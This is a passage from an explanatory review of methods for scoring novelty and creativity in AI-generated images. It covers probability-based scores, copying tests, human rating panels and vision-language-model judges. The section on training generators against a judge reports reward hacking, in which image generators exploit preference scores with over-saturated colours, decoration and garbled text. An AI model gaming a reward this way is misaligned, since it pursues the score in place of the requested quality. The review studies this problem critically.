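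On randomly chosen images from all the versions, distance had a correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings of how novel the shapes were. But average brightness, which is not a plausible measure of novelty, had a correlation of 0.65.

### How a fruit became a human figure

Since improbable images include failures, Song and Elgammal normally train with two safeguards, which they call pullback mechanisms. The first, the anchor, is the CLIP similarity between the image and its prompt, as in CLIPScore. When this similarity falls too low, training switches from making images less probable to raising the similarity until it recovers. The second is a vision-language model that checks every 25 steps whether a finished image still shows, for example, a fruit. If the check fails, the run ends.

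They tested the safeguards by removing one at a time while generating images of fruits. Without the anchor, the images gradually stopped showing fruits. Without the vision-language model, the main subject turned into a human figure with small fruit motifs. The motifs kept the CLIP similarity acceptable, so the anchor didn't correct the change, but the vision-language model would have ended the run.

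This failure could also occur outside that one training method. A researcher who multiplied −log P by CLIPScore to reward images that were both novel and relevant could give a high score to the same human figure.

Even with both safeguards, a picture can be improbable and recognisable without being any good. In one series of handbags, the model first lowered the probability by changing the background in unappealing ways. The researchers fitted a second Gaussian to those images and penalised anything similar. The model then produced an ugly style, which they also penalised, before it produced new shapes and colour patterns that they liked. The formula did not measure appeal, so people had to judge it themselves.

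In a separate survey covering eight image subjects, most participants found these pictures more creative than those of a rival method, ConceptLab (75% for vehicles and 70.8% for aliens). The survey tested the whole system, including the safeguards, so it is not evidence for −log P as a score.

### Unlike any known kind of pet

*ConceptLab* (2023) measures novelty with words instead of a sample of images. Golan and colleagues use a version of its score:

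relative score = similarity to the category − highest similarity to any known kind

The similarities are CLIP cosines between the image and phrases such as "A photo of a pet" and "A photo of a cat". Golan and colleagues call the result "relative typicality", a confusing name because a higher value means a less typical image. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Picture | Similarity to "pet" | Highest similarity to a known pet | Relative score |
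|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 0.27 | 0.29 (cat) | −0.02 |
| Unfamiliar furry animal | 0.26 | 0.22 (hamster) | 0.04 |
| Bowl of fruit | 0.17 | 0.16 (bird) | 0.01 |

If the score measured only distance from known pets, the bowl of fruit would score highest. Similarity to "pet" is therefore the score's check on value, but it tests only whether the picture belongs to the category. A high CLIP similarity is also easy to get. *ConceptLab* reports that a model trained to raise its images' similarity to a category may start writing words in the picture instead of drawing the object.

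The score also depends on which kinds are on the list. Golan and colleagues used a list of ten pets: cat, dog, hamster, rabbit, bird, fish, turtle, mouse, gerbil and insect. An ordinary photograph of a ferret or a snake might therefore score as a novel pet.

The novelty ratings from their user study allow a rough check of the score, although the ratings cover eight categories and the relative scores only four:

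| Method | Relative score × 100 | Novelty rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.64 | not rated |
| Prompt asking for something "creative" | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| C3 | 1.08 | 2.93 |
| ConceptLab | 1.92 | 3.50 |
| The paper's own method | 2.10 | 4.55 |

Golan and colleagues suggest that a positive score indicates a successful creative image, but ordinary pictures average 1.64. The score puts the two most novel methods in the right order but fails for C3, a method that amplifies some of a diffusion model's internal features and mainly changes colours and textures. The score can reflect the novelty of a new species, but not of a familiar animal in an unfamiliar style. C3's pets were still recognisable dogs and cats, so they scored lower than pictures from an ordinary prompt, although people found C3's pictures clearly more novel than those from creative prompting.

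In ConceptLab's own study, thirty people rated how well pictures fitted a broad category while avoiding particular kinds, such as a pet that was neither a cat nor a dog. ConceptLab averaged 3.77 out of 5, compared with 1.90 for Stable Diffusion 2 with the unwanted kinds listed in a negative prompt. Those ratings show that ConceptLab followed the constraints better, but the participants weren't asked about creativity.

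### Rarity among real photographs

*Rarity Score* compares a generated image with real ones, using the same spheres around real images as precision does. The spheres are small where real images are crowded and large where they are sparse, so their size can measure rarity:

rarity = radius of the smallest sphere that contains the generated image

Suppose there is one feature, and the real images are at 1, 2, 3, 10 and 15. For simplicity, each sphere reaches the nearest neighbour instead of the third-nearest. The first three spheres then have a radius of 1 and the last two a radius of 5. A generated image at 2.4 has a rarity of 1, and one at 12 has a rarity of 5. An image at 30 is outside every sphere and gets no score.

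In tests on GAN-generated images, the rarity scores mostly made sense. The lowest-scoring faces were clear, formal portraits, and the highest-scoring ones had colourful make-up or fancy hats. Among wild animals, typical tigers scored low and pale-furred lionesses scored high.

As a check on value, the method leaves images outside the spheres unscored, because many of them are malformed. This also excludes any image that is sufficiently original. A chair woven from frozen smoke would probably get no score. An exact copy of the real image at 10, however, would get a rarity of 5, the same as the new image at 12. Rarity is therefore better suited to finding the more unusual of a generator's conventional images than to finding unprecedented ones.

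### Tests for copied training images

The opposite approach is to look for images that definitely aren't new, such as copies of training images, but copies are hard to detect. Stein and colleagues searched 100,000 images from each of their 41 generators for near-identical training images. They found clear copies on CIFAR10, the collection of tiny pictures, but no conclusive pixel-level copies on the three larger collections. They then tried three automatic measures of copying, and none was reliable. Two of them gave nearly the same results when test images that the generators weren't trained on replaced the training images, so these measures must have been responding to something other than copying.

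*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) explains one way this can happen. An established test checks whether generated images are closer to the training images than other real images are. But a generator that makes only very typical pictures is close to all real images, whether it trained on them or not. In a simulation, the test reported copying with high confidence for a generator that had no access to the training set. In practice, it flagged 10 of 24 image generators that had copied essentially nothing.

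Their alternative uses training images and an equal number of held-out images, which come from the same source but played no part in training. It works as follows:

1. Count the generated images that nearly coincide with a training image, and subtract the number that nearly coincide with a held-out image.
2. Shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" at random and repeat the count. Do this 199 times.
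3. If the true labels give a larger difference than almost all the shuffled ones, conclude that the generator copies.

A generator that only makes typical pictures should be equally close to both groups, so shuffling the labels should make no difference. The new test caught all four generators that copied heavily and flagged none of the 24. Models trained on more images copied far less. Of 500 pictures from a small diffusion model trained on 200 images, 401 were copies. Two models trained on 1,000 images made two and six copies, and with 50,000 training images there were none.

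Testing a single image needs a different comparison. A picture generated from a photograph's caption will usually resemble that photograph more than random ones, because the caption describes it. When Majhi and Bagchi didn't account for this, they got 596 false alarms from 2,365 photographs that the model hadn't memorised. They therefore compared each suspected copy with pictures generated from the captions of 300 such photographs. Using the typical similarity of the generated pictures, this identified 36 of the 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to reproduce. Using only the most similar picture, it identified about 46. Only 2.1% of the generated pictures matched at pixel level, but most of the others reproduced the layout.

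Passing a copying test is very weak evidence of novelty. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) found near-duplicates so hard to obtain from modern models that its 1,200 test pairs include only about 25. About 200 more pairs share a style or overall look but show different objects, and a test for near-duplicates would miss them. A newly generated picture of a golden retriever on a lawn would pass, and so would random pixels, because copying tests don't check whether an image has value. They also require the generator's training images, which people outside the company that made it usually don't have.

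### Different networks find different images novel

All these scores depend on how a neural network measures similarity. *Rarity Score* repeated its test on generated faces with three networks. With VGG-16, trained to recognise ImageNet's categories, the rarest faces often had colourful face paint. With DINO, trained without labels, they were turned at unusual angles. Babies were among the least rare faces only with CLIP, perhaps because it represents them as similar to one another. The choice of network should therefore depend on the kind of novelty wanted, such as unusual poses for a portrait photographer (DINO) or unusual face paint for a make-up artist (VGG-16).

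The network can also affect how unusual AI images seem as a group. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which proposes a test of distinctiveness for intellectual property law, compared AI-generated images with human art. The difference was largest when measured with CLIP and smallest in the compressed representation that the generator itself uses. DreamSim, a network adjusted to match people's judgments of similarity, gave a result in between. The paper takes the CLIP result as a sign that AI images are genuine outliers among human works, but the DreamSim result suggests that people would see less of a difference.

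The comparison set matters just as much. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) scored each entry's novelty as the inverse of its predicted probability, using a model trained on embeddings from half of the competitions and applied to the other half. A picture in a style no other entrant had used would therefore count as novel, even if the style was common outside the competitions. That may be the right standard for judging a competition, but a high score is only weak evidence that the picture is new to the world.

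### Noise is novel too

An image of random pixels is unlike almost any picture people make, so a score that rewards only distance or improbability could rank it above any artwork. The study of art competitions acknowledges that its novel images are "not necessarily aesthetically or semantically valuable".

*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) offers a different way to exclude noise, based on how much an observer can learn. Finding a pattern in data lets an observer describe the data more briefly, and the theory defines interestingness as how quickly that description is getting shorter. Random pixels contain no pattern to find, so they never become interesting, however improbable they are. A blank page isn't interesting either, because its pattern is already obvious. An unfamiliar style would be interesting while a viewer was gradually working out its rules. But scoring an image this way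 would require a model of what a particular viewer already knows and how they learn, and building one is much harder than fitting a Gaussian to 5,000 embeddings.

The practical checks are cruder and mostly test whether an image still belongs to its category or is close enough to real photographs. This keeps out noise, but it also limits how original an image can be, because an object that made people reconsider what counts as a chair might fail the category check. A chair with its seat covered in keys for no reason would pass. It could also be improbable and absent from the training images, but none of these scores would measure whether it was worth making.

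## People and vision-language models as judges of creativity

People can judge whether an unusual picture was worth making, which no measure of distance or probability can do. But panels of experts are too slow and expensive for most image research, so researchers often pay members of the public to rate images online. Some now use a vision-language model instead.

### Collecting ratings from the public

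To collect creativity ratings, Chhetri and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant rated 45 images in random order, which took about half an hour and paid $10. The researchers included two trap questions that required a particular score, and excluded anyone who missed both. With 20 raters, the payments come to about $4.44 per image before the website's fees. Rating 30,000 images from a single generator at that price would cost about $133,000.

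Using fewer raters saves money but makes the ratings noisier. Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, used 992 AI-generated images that three trained raters had scored with a reliability of 0.66. If that figure is the reliability of the three raters' average score, even a perfect judge of creativity would be expected to correlate with that average at only about √0.66, or 0.81.

Rating scales also cause problems. In a pilot, Chhetri and colleagues chose 14 of their 45 pictures to represent a 6 or 7 for novelty, but none received an average rating as high as 6, probably because participants had seen no examples of a 7. Comparing two pictures avoids this problem, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which is better. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) asked people to choose between pictures made for the same task, considering usefulness, expressiveness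 and freshness together. But 45 images make 990 pairs to compare, and even the image that wins the most comparisons may be dull.

The wording of the question can change people's answers. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real faces, people tended to rank the ones they found attractive higher, even when the instructions were to rank by "image fidelity/quality". The effect was stronger when the criterion was "aesthetic preference". In a simulated leaderboard based on these choices, attractive AI faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning roughly two comparisons in three. Attractiveness could bias judgments of creativity in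 the same way if the images include people.

Creativity ratings also depend on the rater. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, gave 255 raters a questionnaire about how strongly they respond to art. The more responsive half gave higher creativity scores, but both halves rated artists' drawings most creative and the least guided AI drawings least creative. Culture might make a bigger difference. Chhetri and colleagues recruited only in the United States and left pictures of specific cultural practices out of their novelty set. They acknowledge that people elsewhere might rate images differently.

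Some researchers deliberately remove disagreement from their data. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe how the developers of HPSv3, a successor to the preference score HPS-v2.1, did this. Nearly 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. To qualify, they had to match professional artists' judgments at least 80% of the time, and the developers trained the model only on pairs of images where confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%. This makes the data cleaner, but it discards images that people disagree about, and people often disagree about unconventional art.

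### An estimator built on novelty, surprise and arousal

Chhetri and colleagues wanted to predict people's creativity ratings automatically. Their method estimates an image's novelty, surprise and arousal, then combines them into a creativity score.

The first two methods tested for judging novelty work from pixels. One used ResNets, networks that learn visual patterns from labelled examples. Their accuracy ranged from 25% to 65%, and training was unstable. The other, called mean-shift, measures how anomalous patches of an image are compared with ordinary pictures. Its anomaly scores averaged 0.64 for the least novel pictures and 0.51 for the most novel, the reverse of the expected order.

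The researchers concluded that judging novelty requires knowledge of the world, not just pixel statistics. That is plausible, but the failure of the ResNets is weak evidence for it. They were trained on only 45 different pictures, each rotated 40 ways, which is very little data for a neural network. Orwig and Beaty mention earlier work in which image classifiers trained on human-scored drawings reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.85 with people's scores.

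Chhetri and colleagues then turned to a vision-language model, OpenAI's o3, and wrote its prompts from participants' own explanations of their ratings. Each prompt asked for a score from 1 to 100, which the researchers converted to the participants' scale. The criteria were:

- **Novelty:** whether the image is familiar or unique, whether it has a plain background, and whether it is a photograph or something artificial.
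- **Surprise:** whether the scene is possible, whether its subject is out of place, and whether the viewer has met the idea before.
- **Arousal:** how strongly the image stirs emotion, how compelling its subject is, and whether it is memorable.

They later dropped the background criterion because participants in the main experiment hadn't mentioned it. The criterion about photographs is a bigger problem for anyone comparing image generators. The prompt specified a low score for a photograph and a high one for a stylised or computer-generated picture. A cartoon of an ordinary kitchen chair would therefore score higher for novelty than a photograph of the same chair.

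The main experiment had 60 participants, 20 for each of three dimensions: novelty, surprise and arousal. Each dimension had its own 45 images. The novelty set came mostly from photo websites and the arousal set from a collection of emotional photographs. The researchers generated the surprise set with AI, and its images ranged from a spoon beside a plate to a frog playing the guitar. Participants rated each image on its set's dimension and on creativity. Creativity ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with novelty, 0.76 with surprise and 0.60 with arousal.

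These correlations probably overstate how closely the dimensions track creativity. The same person gave both ratings for an image, after reading a definition of the dimension, so some participants may have given similar numbers twice. The researchers had also chosen images that covered a wide range, which raises a correlation. The relationship would probably be weaker among images that vary less, such as twenty inventive pictures of chairs. Because the three sets contained different images, the correlations don't show that novelty matters more to creativity than arousal does.

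### What a relative accuracy of 78% means

The vision-language model's estimates compared with people's average ratings as follows:

| Dimension | Exact agreement | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 67% | 90% |
| Surprise | 13% | 76% |
| Arousal | 4% | 72% |

Exact agreement is very low, at about six of the 45 images for surprise and two for arousal. People's average ratings ran from 1 to 6 for surprise and from 1 to 7 for arousal, so picking whole numbers at random would have matched about 17% and 14% of them. A model that does worse than random guessing may be consistently too high or too low, in which case it could still rank the images well. A correlation between its estimates and people's ratings would have shown whether it does, but the paper gives only the two kinds of accuracy.

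Relative accuracy gives partial credit for near misses:

relative accuracy = 1 − (size of the error / largest error possible for that image)

If people give an image 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible error is 3, so an estimate of 3 is 67% accurate. This measure is lenient. Suppose a program ignores the image and always answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7:

| People's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
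|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy of answering 4 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 60% | 50% |

The program averages 67% if people's ratings are evenly spread. It does better if the ratings cluster in the middle, as averages of many people's ratings often do. For example, it averages 77% if 30% of images are rated 4, 20% each are rated 3 and 5, 10% each are rated 2 and 6, and 5% each are rated 1 and 7.

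Chhetri and colleagues tried four standard machine-learning methods for predicting the final creativity score, with relative accuracy between 77.2% and 78.4%. They considered anything above 70% acceptable, but giving every image the same score would nearly reach that threshold if the ratings were evenly spread, and could easily pass it if they were clustered. Without that baseline for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 78% comes from information in the image. The novelty result is more convincing because its exact and relative accuracy are both well above chance.

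The paper also says that its estimated creativity scores are "statistically equivalent to human ratings of creativity", but its significance tests don't support this. The tests compared two sets of the program's predictions with each other, not with human creativity ratings. One set was based on the vision-language model's estimates of the three dimensions, and the other was based partly on people's ratings of them. The inputs also overlapped heavily, because people had rated each image on only one dimension and the researchers used the model's estimates for the other two in both sets.

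The tests found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.95, but this doesn't prove equivalence. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to choose a margin in advance, such as half a point, and show that the true difference was very likely smaller. Even that wouldn't be enough if they compared only averages. If people's ratings average 4, a program that gives every image a 4 matches that average without distinguishing creative images from dull ones.

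Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the vision-language model's estimates are not equivalent to people's ratings. When the researchers predicted creativity from novelty alone or surprise alone, people's ratings worked significantly better than the model's estimates with all four methods. The estimator also doesn't measure value, so a chair pointlessly covered in keys could get a high score.

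### CreBench and its trained judge

In *CreBench*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on experts' ratings instead of writing prompts. They gave 512 secondary-school students open-ended design problems, such as getting cargo across a river, and also collected AI solutions. For each of about 2,200 solutions, they kept the written idea, a log of how the drawing developed, and the finished drawing. Three experts rated every solution on 12 dimensions, for a total of 79,200 judgments.

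The experts agreed well, with a reliability of 0.78. Xue and colleagues call their procedure the Consensual Assessment Technique, as the 2023 study of DALL·E's images did, but they gave the experts detailed criteria, two training sessions and regular meetings to align their standards. Some of the agreement therefore reflects a shared rubric rather than independent opinions.

Half of the data went into training their judge, CreExpert, which started from an open model called LLaVA-1.5. On the other half, the correlations with the experts' ratings were:

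| Part of the solution | Dimensions | CreExpert | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Originality, appropriateness | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Process | Preparation, divergence, structuring, evaluation, elaboration | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Finished drawing | Effectiveness, aesthetics, novelty, manufacturability, systemic complexity | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Overall | All three parts | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

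The comparison favours CreExpert because it was trained on the same experts' ratings of the same four problems, while GPT-4V and the other general models were not. Its large overall lead comes mostly from the written ideas. Someone scoring generated images has only the finished picture, and on pictures CreExpert's lead over GPT-4V shrinks from 0.69 to 0.13. On one of the four problems, its correlation with the experts' ratings of the drawing's novelty was 0.20, barely above the baseline's 0.17.

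The rubric suits engineering problems better than illustration. It gives anything physically impossible 1 out of 5 for manufacturability, the lowest mark. That is sensible for a device that has to cross a river, but an illustration of a chair woven from frozen smoke would get the same mark.

### Polished, busy and familiar images

General-purpose models have improved since GPT-4V. Orwig and Beaty asked six models from 2026, used without special training, to rate creativity from 1 to 5. On the 992 AI-generated images, the correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.68, which is good given how noisy the ratings were. On 1,500 hand-drawn sketches, they ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash.

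One weakness of the models is that their agreement with people about the sketches partly reflected edge density, the share of a picture's pixels that lie on a sharp edge. Orwig and Beaty used edge density as a rough indicator of how much there is to see. On the sketches, it alone had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, higher than that of five of the six models. When the researchers controlled for it, the models' correlations fell to between 0.17 and 0.56. On the AI-generated images, edge density mattered much less, and controlling for it changed almost nothing.

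The models were also too generous to AI-generated images and too harsh on sketches:

| Pictures | People's average rating | Models' average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 2.39 | 2.67 to 3.63 |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 2.95 | 1.79 to 2.19 |

The models were instructed to focus on the originality of the idea in the sketches, not artistic quality. A bias like this need not affect the ranking of equally polished images, but it could decide the result if one generator makes glossy renderings and another makes loose ink drawings.

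Asking three of the models to reason before answering didn't help; it changed the correlations by between −0.075 and +0.012. The correlation with people's ratings was only slightly higher when a model had recognised what a sketch showed (0.49) than when it hadn't (0.43), so the models' scores seem to depend largely on general visual features. That is a concern if the creativity lies in the idea. If a model mistakes a whale for a teapot, its score can't reflect whether the whale was a clever use of the starting shape.

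Orwig and Beaty suggest that models may also rate images more highly when they resemble the models' own output or training data. Their study can't separate this familiarity from polish, but Rondini and colleagues' study helps because its AI-generated pictures imitated people's simple pencil drawings. People rated the human drawings as clearly more creative. GPT-4o's ratings showed no significant difference between human and AI drawings, and its highest originality ratings went to AI drawings based on human ideas. Polish alone is therefore unlikely to explain its relatively high ratings of the AI drawings. GPT-4o is an older model, though, and newer models might do better on the same drawings.

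Judges can also overlook defects. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a vision-language model's ratings of prompt relevance and aesthetics matched people's ratings about as closely as people's ratings matched each other. But the model rated faults such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts too leniently.

The bias towards conventional beauty is stronger in models trained to predict people's preferences. Guo and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for qualities such as poor lighting or negative emotion, and tested whether preference models could tell which of two pictures fitted the prompt better. HPSv3 chose correctly only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, while a plain version of CLIP was right 91% of the time. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would rank them tenth of twelve, below most modern image generators. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI images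 can score between 10 and 15.

This makes HPSv3 a bad substitute for a creativity judge, but it isn't a malfunction, because HPSv3's developers built it to predict general taste. Mannering and colleagues found a similar problem with faces. When they edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of five preference models. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that training a vision-language model on preferences weakens its understanding of what an image shows.

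### Training generators against a judge

A judge's biases matter more when developers use its scores to train a generator, because the generator learns to produce images that the judge overrates. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with several scores. Training with the preference score HPS led to vivid, over-saturated colours. Training with scores that checked whether the right objects were present led to simpler, less varied scenes centred on those objects. Malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, still appeared with every score.

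The scores had trouble detecting such faults. Across 202 pairs of one flawed and one flawless picture, HPS scored the flawless one higher 53% of the time. UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge, reached 65% when ties counted as half. A judge that the researchers designed to detect these faults reached 80%, and adding it to the training made the images more realistic.

A better preference model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained one on about five million human votes and used it to improve the generator FLUX.2-dev. The preference model's score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. The generator added generic decoration and sometimes didn't follow the prompt. Even after they added checks for the prompt's contents, it tended to put garbled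 text in pictures and to replace requested illustration styles with photorealism.

Training against a score can also reduce variety, as the experiments with HPS-v2.1 showed. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) explains that the judge scores each image separately, so a generator gets no higher score for making varied images. As a simplified example, suppose a generator uses two styles equally often, they score 8.0 and 7.9, and each round of training weights each style's share by its score. Although the scores are almost equal, the first style accounts for about 78% of the images after 100 rounds and about 98% after 300.

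The loss of variety depends on the method and the length of training. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports more detailed images with no loss of variety at first, but less variety and over-saturated colours when training continued for much longer. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports that a method that optimises the starting noise kept 99.7% of the original variety after 800 training steps with an aesthetic score as the reward.

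Ban and colleagues also had to decide when a generator may add things the prompt didn't mention. They first penalised such additions for every prompt, which removed unwanted decoration but also reduced some backgrounds to flat white. So they had a language model sort the prompts by how much freedom each allowed, and applied the penalty only to the strict ones. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, for instance, would probably accept a woman or some flowers. With this change, a vision-language judge preferred the trained generator to the original in 64% of comparisons, up from 60%. The complete method raised FLUX.2-dev's rating from 1,133 to 1,202 on a public leaderboard where people vote without knowing which model made each picture.

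None of these experiments used a creativity rating as the training target, but doing so could go wrong. A generator trained on scores from Chhetri and colleagues' novelty prompt could raise its score by turning every photograph into a cartoon, and one trained on the sketch judges' ratings might just learn to draw more lines.

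## Meaning, context and process that the image does not show

In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an art exhibition under the title *Fountain*. Apart from a signature, it looked like any other urinal of the same model, so a picture of it doesn't show why people consider it creative. A score calculated from such a picture has the same limitation, whichever network or formula it uses. The general argument is:

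1. A score calculated from an image, its prompt and a reference set gives the same result whenever those three inputs are the same.
2. People can reasonably judge one of two identical images more creative than the other, because of who made it, when or why.
3. So no such score can match people's judgments of creativity in every case.

The first step is true of any fixed formula. A vision-language model's output may vary when the same question is repeated, but only at random. The second step needs testing.

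Suppose two artists draw the same chair woven from frozen smoke, one in 1990 and the other in 2020. Only the earlier drawing is historically creative, in Boden's sense. A novelty score could distinguish the two if each drawing had its own reference set, containing only pictures that existed when it was made. The inputs would then differ, so the argument wouldn't apply.

Suppose two people draw the chair in 2020, one by tracing the 1990 drawing and the other without ever having seen it. Only the second person has had a new idea, but the picture, the prompt and the reference set are the same in both cases, so no score computed from those inputs could distinguish between them.

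*Fountain* is harder to interpret. You could say that Duchamp's decision to exhibit a urinal was creative, but that the urinal itself was as ordinary as the others from the factory. Identical objects would then still be equally creative, but the score would be measuring the object when the creativity was in the decision.

The argument doesn't show how often a score will be wrong. If experts rate two identical images 2 and 4, the best single score for both is 3, which is wrong by 1 each time. But if such pairs are rare, the score could still agree well with people overall. The argument also doesn't apply to evaluations that use more information, such as the design-process logs that Xue and colleagues gave their judges.

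### Titles and the stories behind pictures

In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) imagines an exhibition called "Dots 2008", with two similar paintings of apparently random dots. One artist explains that each dot represents a friend. Its colour shows how the artist feels about them, and its position shows how close they are. The other artist just dabbed on random colours. A visitor wants to buy the painting about friends, but when he returns a week later, he can't tell which one it is and buys neither.

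Colton thinks the visitor's preference is perfectly reasonable. The story is invented, though, so it only illustrates the second step of the argument.

Experiments on titles show that words outside a picture can change how people respond to it, though none of the results is about creativity. Russo describes studies comparing descriptive titles, such as *Woman planting flowers*, with elaborative ones, such as *The Satin Tuning Fork*. With representational art, elaborative titles improved people's aesthetic experience more than descriptive ones did, but not their understanding. With abstract paintings, elaborative titles improved understanding when people had 60 seconds to look, while descriptive titles helped more when they had one second.

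Using the title as the text for CLIPScore wouldn't solve the problem, because an elaborative title isn't meant to be a literal description.

### Ritchie's criteria on six chairs

Researchers in computational creativity, who build programs that write poems, tell jokes or paint, were arguing about whether to judge products or processes long before diffusion models existed. *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) made the most detailed case for judging products.

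Ritchie's criteria use two ratings between 0 and 1, which people usually supply. Typicality is the degree to which an item is an example of the intended class, such as a joke or a picture of a chair. Value is how good an example it is. Ritchie also uses an inspiring set, the existing items that guided the program's construction. For an image generator, the nearest equivalent is probably its training images. He infers novelty from low typicality or from an item's absence from the inspiring set, rather than asking people to rate it.

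Suppose a generator makes six pictures for the prompt "a chair", and people give them these ratings:

| Picture | Typicality | Value | In the inspiring set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chair | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Office chair | 0.9 | 0.5 | No |
| Carved rocking chair | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| Chair woven from frozen smoke | 0.3 | 0.9 | No |
| Chair pointlessly covered in keys | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
| Brown smear | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

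Someone has to choose the thresholds. If 0.7 or more counts as typical or good, and 0.4 or less counts as untypical, some of the 18 criteria give:

| What the criterion measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average typicality | 3.5 / 6 | 0.58 |
| Average value | 3.1 / 6 | 0.52 |
| Good pictures among the typical ones | 1 / 3 | 0.33 |
| Good pictures among the untypical ones | 1 / 3 | 0.33 |
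| Pictures outside the inspiring set | 5 / 6 | 0.83 |
| Good, untypical pictures among the new ones | 1 / 5 | 0.20 |

The last criterion counts the smoke chair but not the smear because people have already rated the value of each picture. A score based only on distance can't reliably make this distinction. The criteria also treat copying more sensibly than FID does. If a generator returned only its training images, its share of pictures outside the inspiring set would be 0.

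The results depend heavily on the thresholds. If 0.5 counts as good, all three typical chairs qualify, and the share of typical pictures that count as good rises from 0.33 to 1. Ritchie reports the same problem with WASP, a program that writes Spanish verse. The share of its typical stanzas that counted as good ranged from 0.28 to 0.89, depending on the thresholds.

Another weakness is that a picture counts as a copy only if it is identical to one in the inspiring set, so changing a single pixel would make it new. Ritchie suggests adding a measure of distance, but that brings back the question of which differences matter. He also intended researchers to choose the criteria that suited their purpose rather than treat all 18 as a checklist, since some reward typicality and others reward its absence.

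### Why Ritchie ignores the process

Ritchie gives two main reasons for judging only products. First, people usually judge human creativity by what someone has made, because they can't observe the thinking behind it. Second, if a definition of creativity already requires a certain kind of process, researchers can't use it to discover which processes produce creative work. He accepts that judging only products may be his "most contentious working assumption".

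Ventura's *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* tests the criteria with an imaginary program called RASTER. The program fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with random black and white, then compares the result with a random picture from the web, also reduced to black and white. RASTER outputs its own image if the two nearly match, and otherwise starts again. There are about 10^47,412 possible images, so RASTER would never finish in practice, but any image it did output would be recognisable.

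Ventura gives RASTER no inspiring set and uses recognisability as the rating for both typicality and value. This makes most of the criteria redundant or inapplicable, and RASTER passes the three that remain. Ventura still thinks RASTER is definitely not creative.

This is a good objection to treating the criteria as sufficient, but a weaker objection to judging products. Each of RASTER's images nearly duplicates a picture that was already on the web, so comparing the images with the web would reveal the duplication even to someone who didn't know how the program worked. The criteria do not detect it because they check for copies only in the inspiring set, which is empty.

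### Perceived skill, appreciation and imagination

Colton replies to Ritchie that people do consider the process, at least in visual art, where they may value the effort and ingenuity behind a painting as well as its appearance. He proposes that software must seem skilful, appreciative and imaginative before people should call it creative. It would produce nothing without skill, nothing of value without appreciation, and only pastiche without imagination.

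AARON, a painting program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, fails this test because it cannot assess its own pictures, although Colton considers it skilful and imaginative. He is willing to call NEvAr creative because it evolves images and selects among them with its own formula.

It is unclear how much appreciation is enough. A diffusion model that returns its first attempt would presumably have none. OpenAI's demonstration of DALL·E might qualify, since it used CLIP to select the images.

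A bigger problem is that developers can influence what people perceive. Colton's program, The Painting Fool, adds brush strokes one at a time while people watch. He reports anecdotal evidence that they valued its paintings more than if the pictures had appeared quickly. A developer could therefore make a generator seem more creative by slowing the display, without changing the finished image.

Knowing the process can also lower people's ratings unfairly. Colton thinks computer art suffers because people assume computers can't be creative. A researcher could measure these effects by showing one group the images alone and another group the same images with an account of how they were made. Any difference in the ratings would come from the account, although deciding how much of it was prejudice would still take some judgment.

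### Saying what creativity means before measuring it

In *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (2012), Anna Jordanous, another researcher in computational creativity, surveyed 75 papers about supposedly creative programs. Only a third of the programs had been evaluated for creativity, and half the papers had no evaluation section. Papers that did evaluate their programs often measured the quality of the output rather than creativity.

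Her procedure, called SPECS, has three steps:

1. State what it means for the system to be creative, both in general and in its particular field.
2. Turn that definition into separate standards.
3. Test the system against each standard and report the results.

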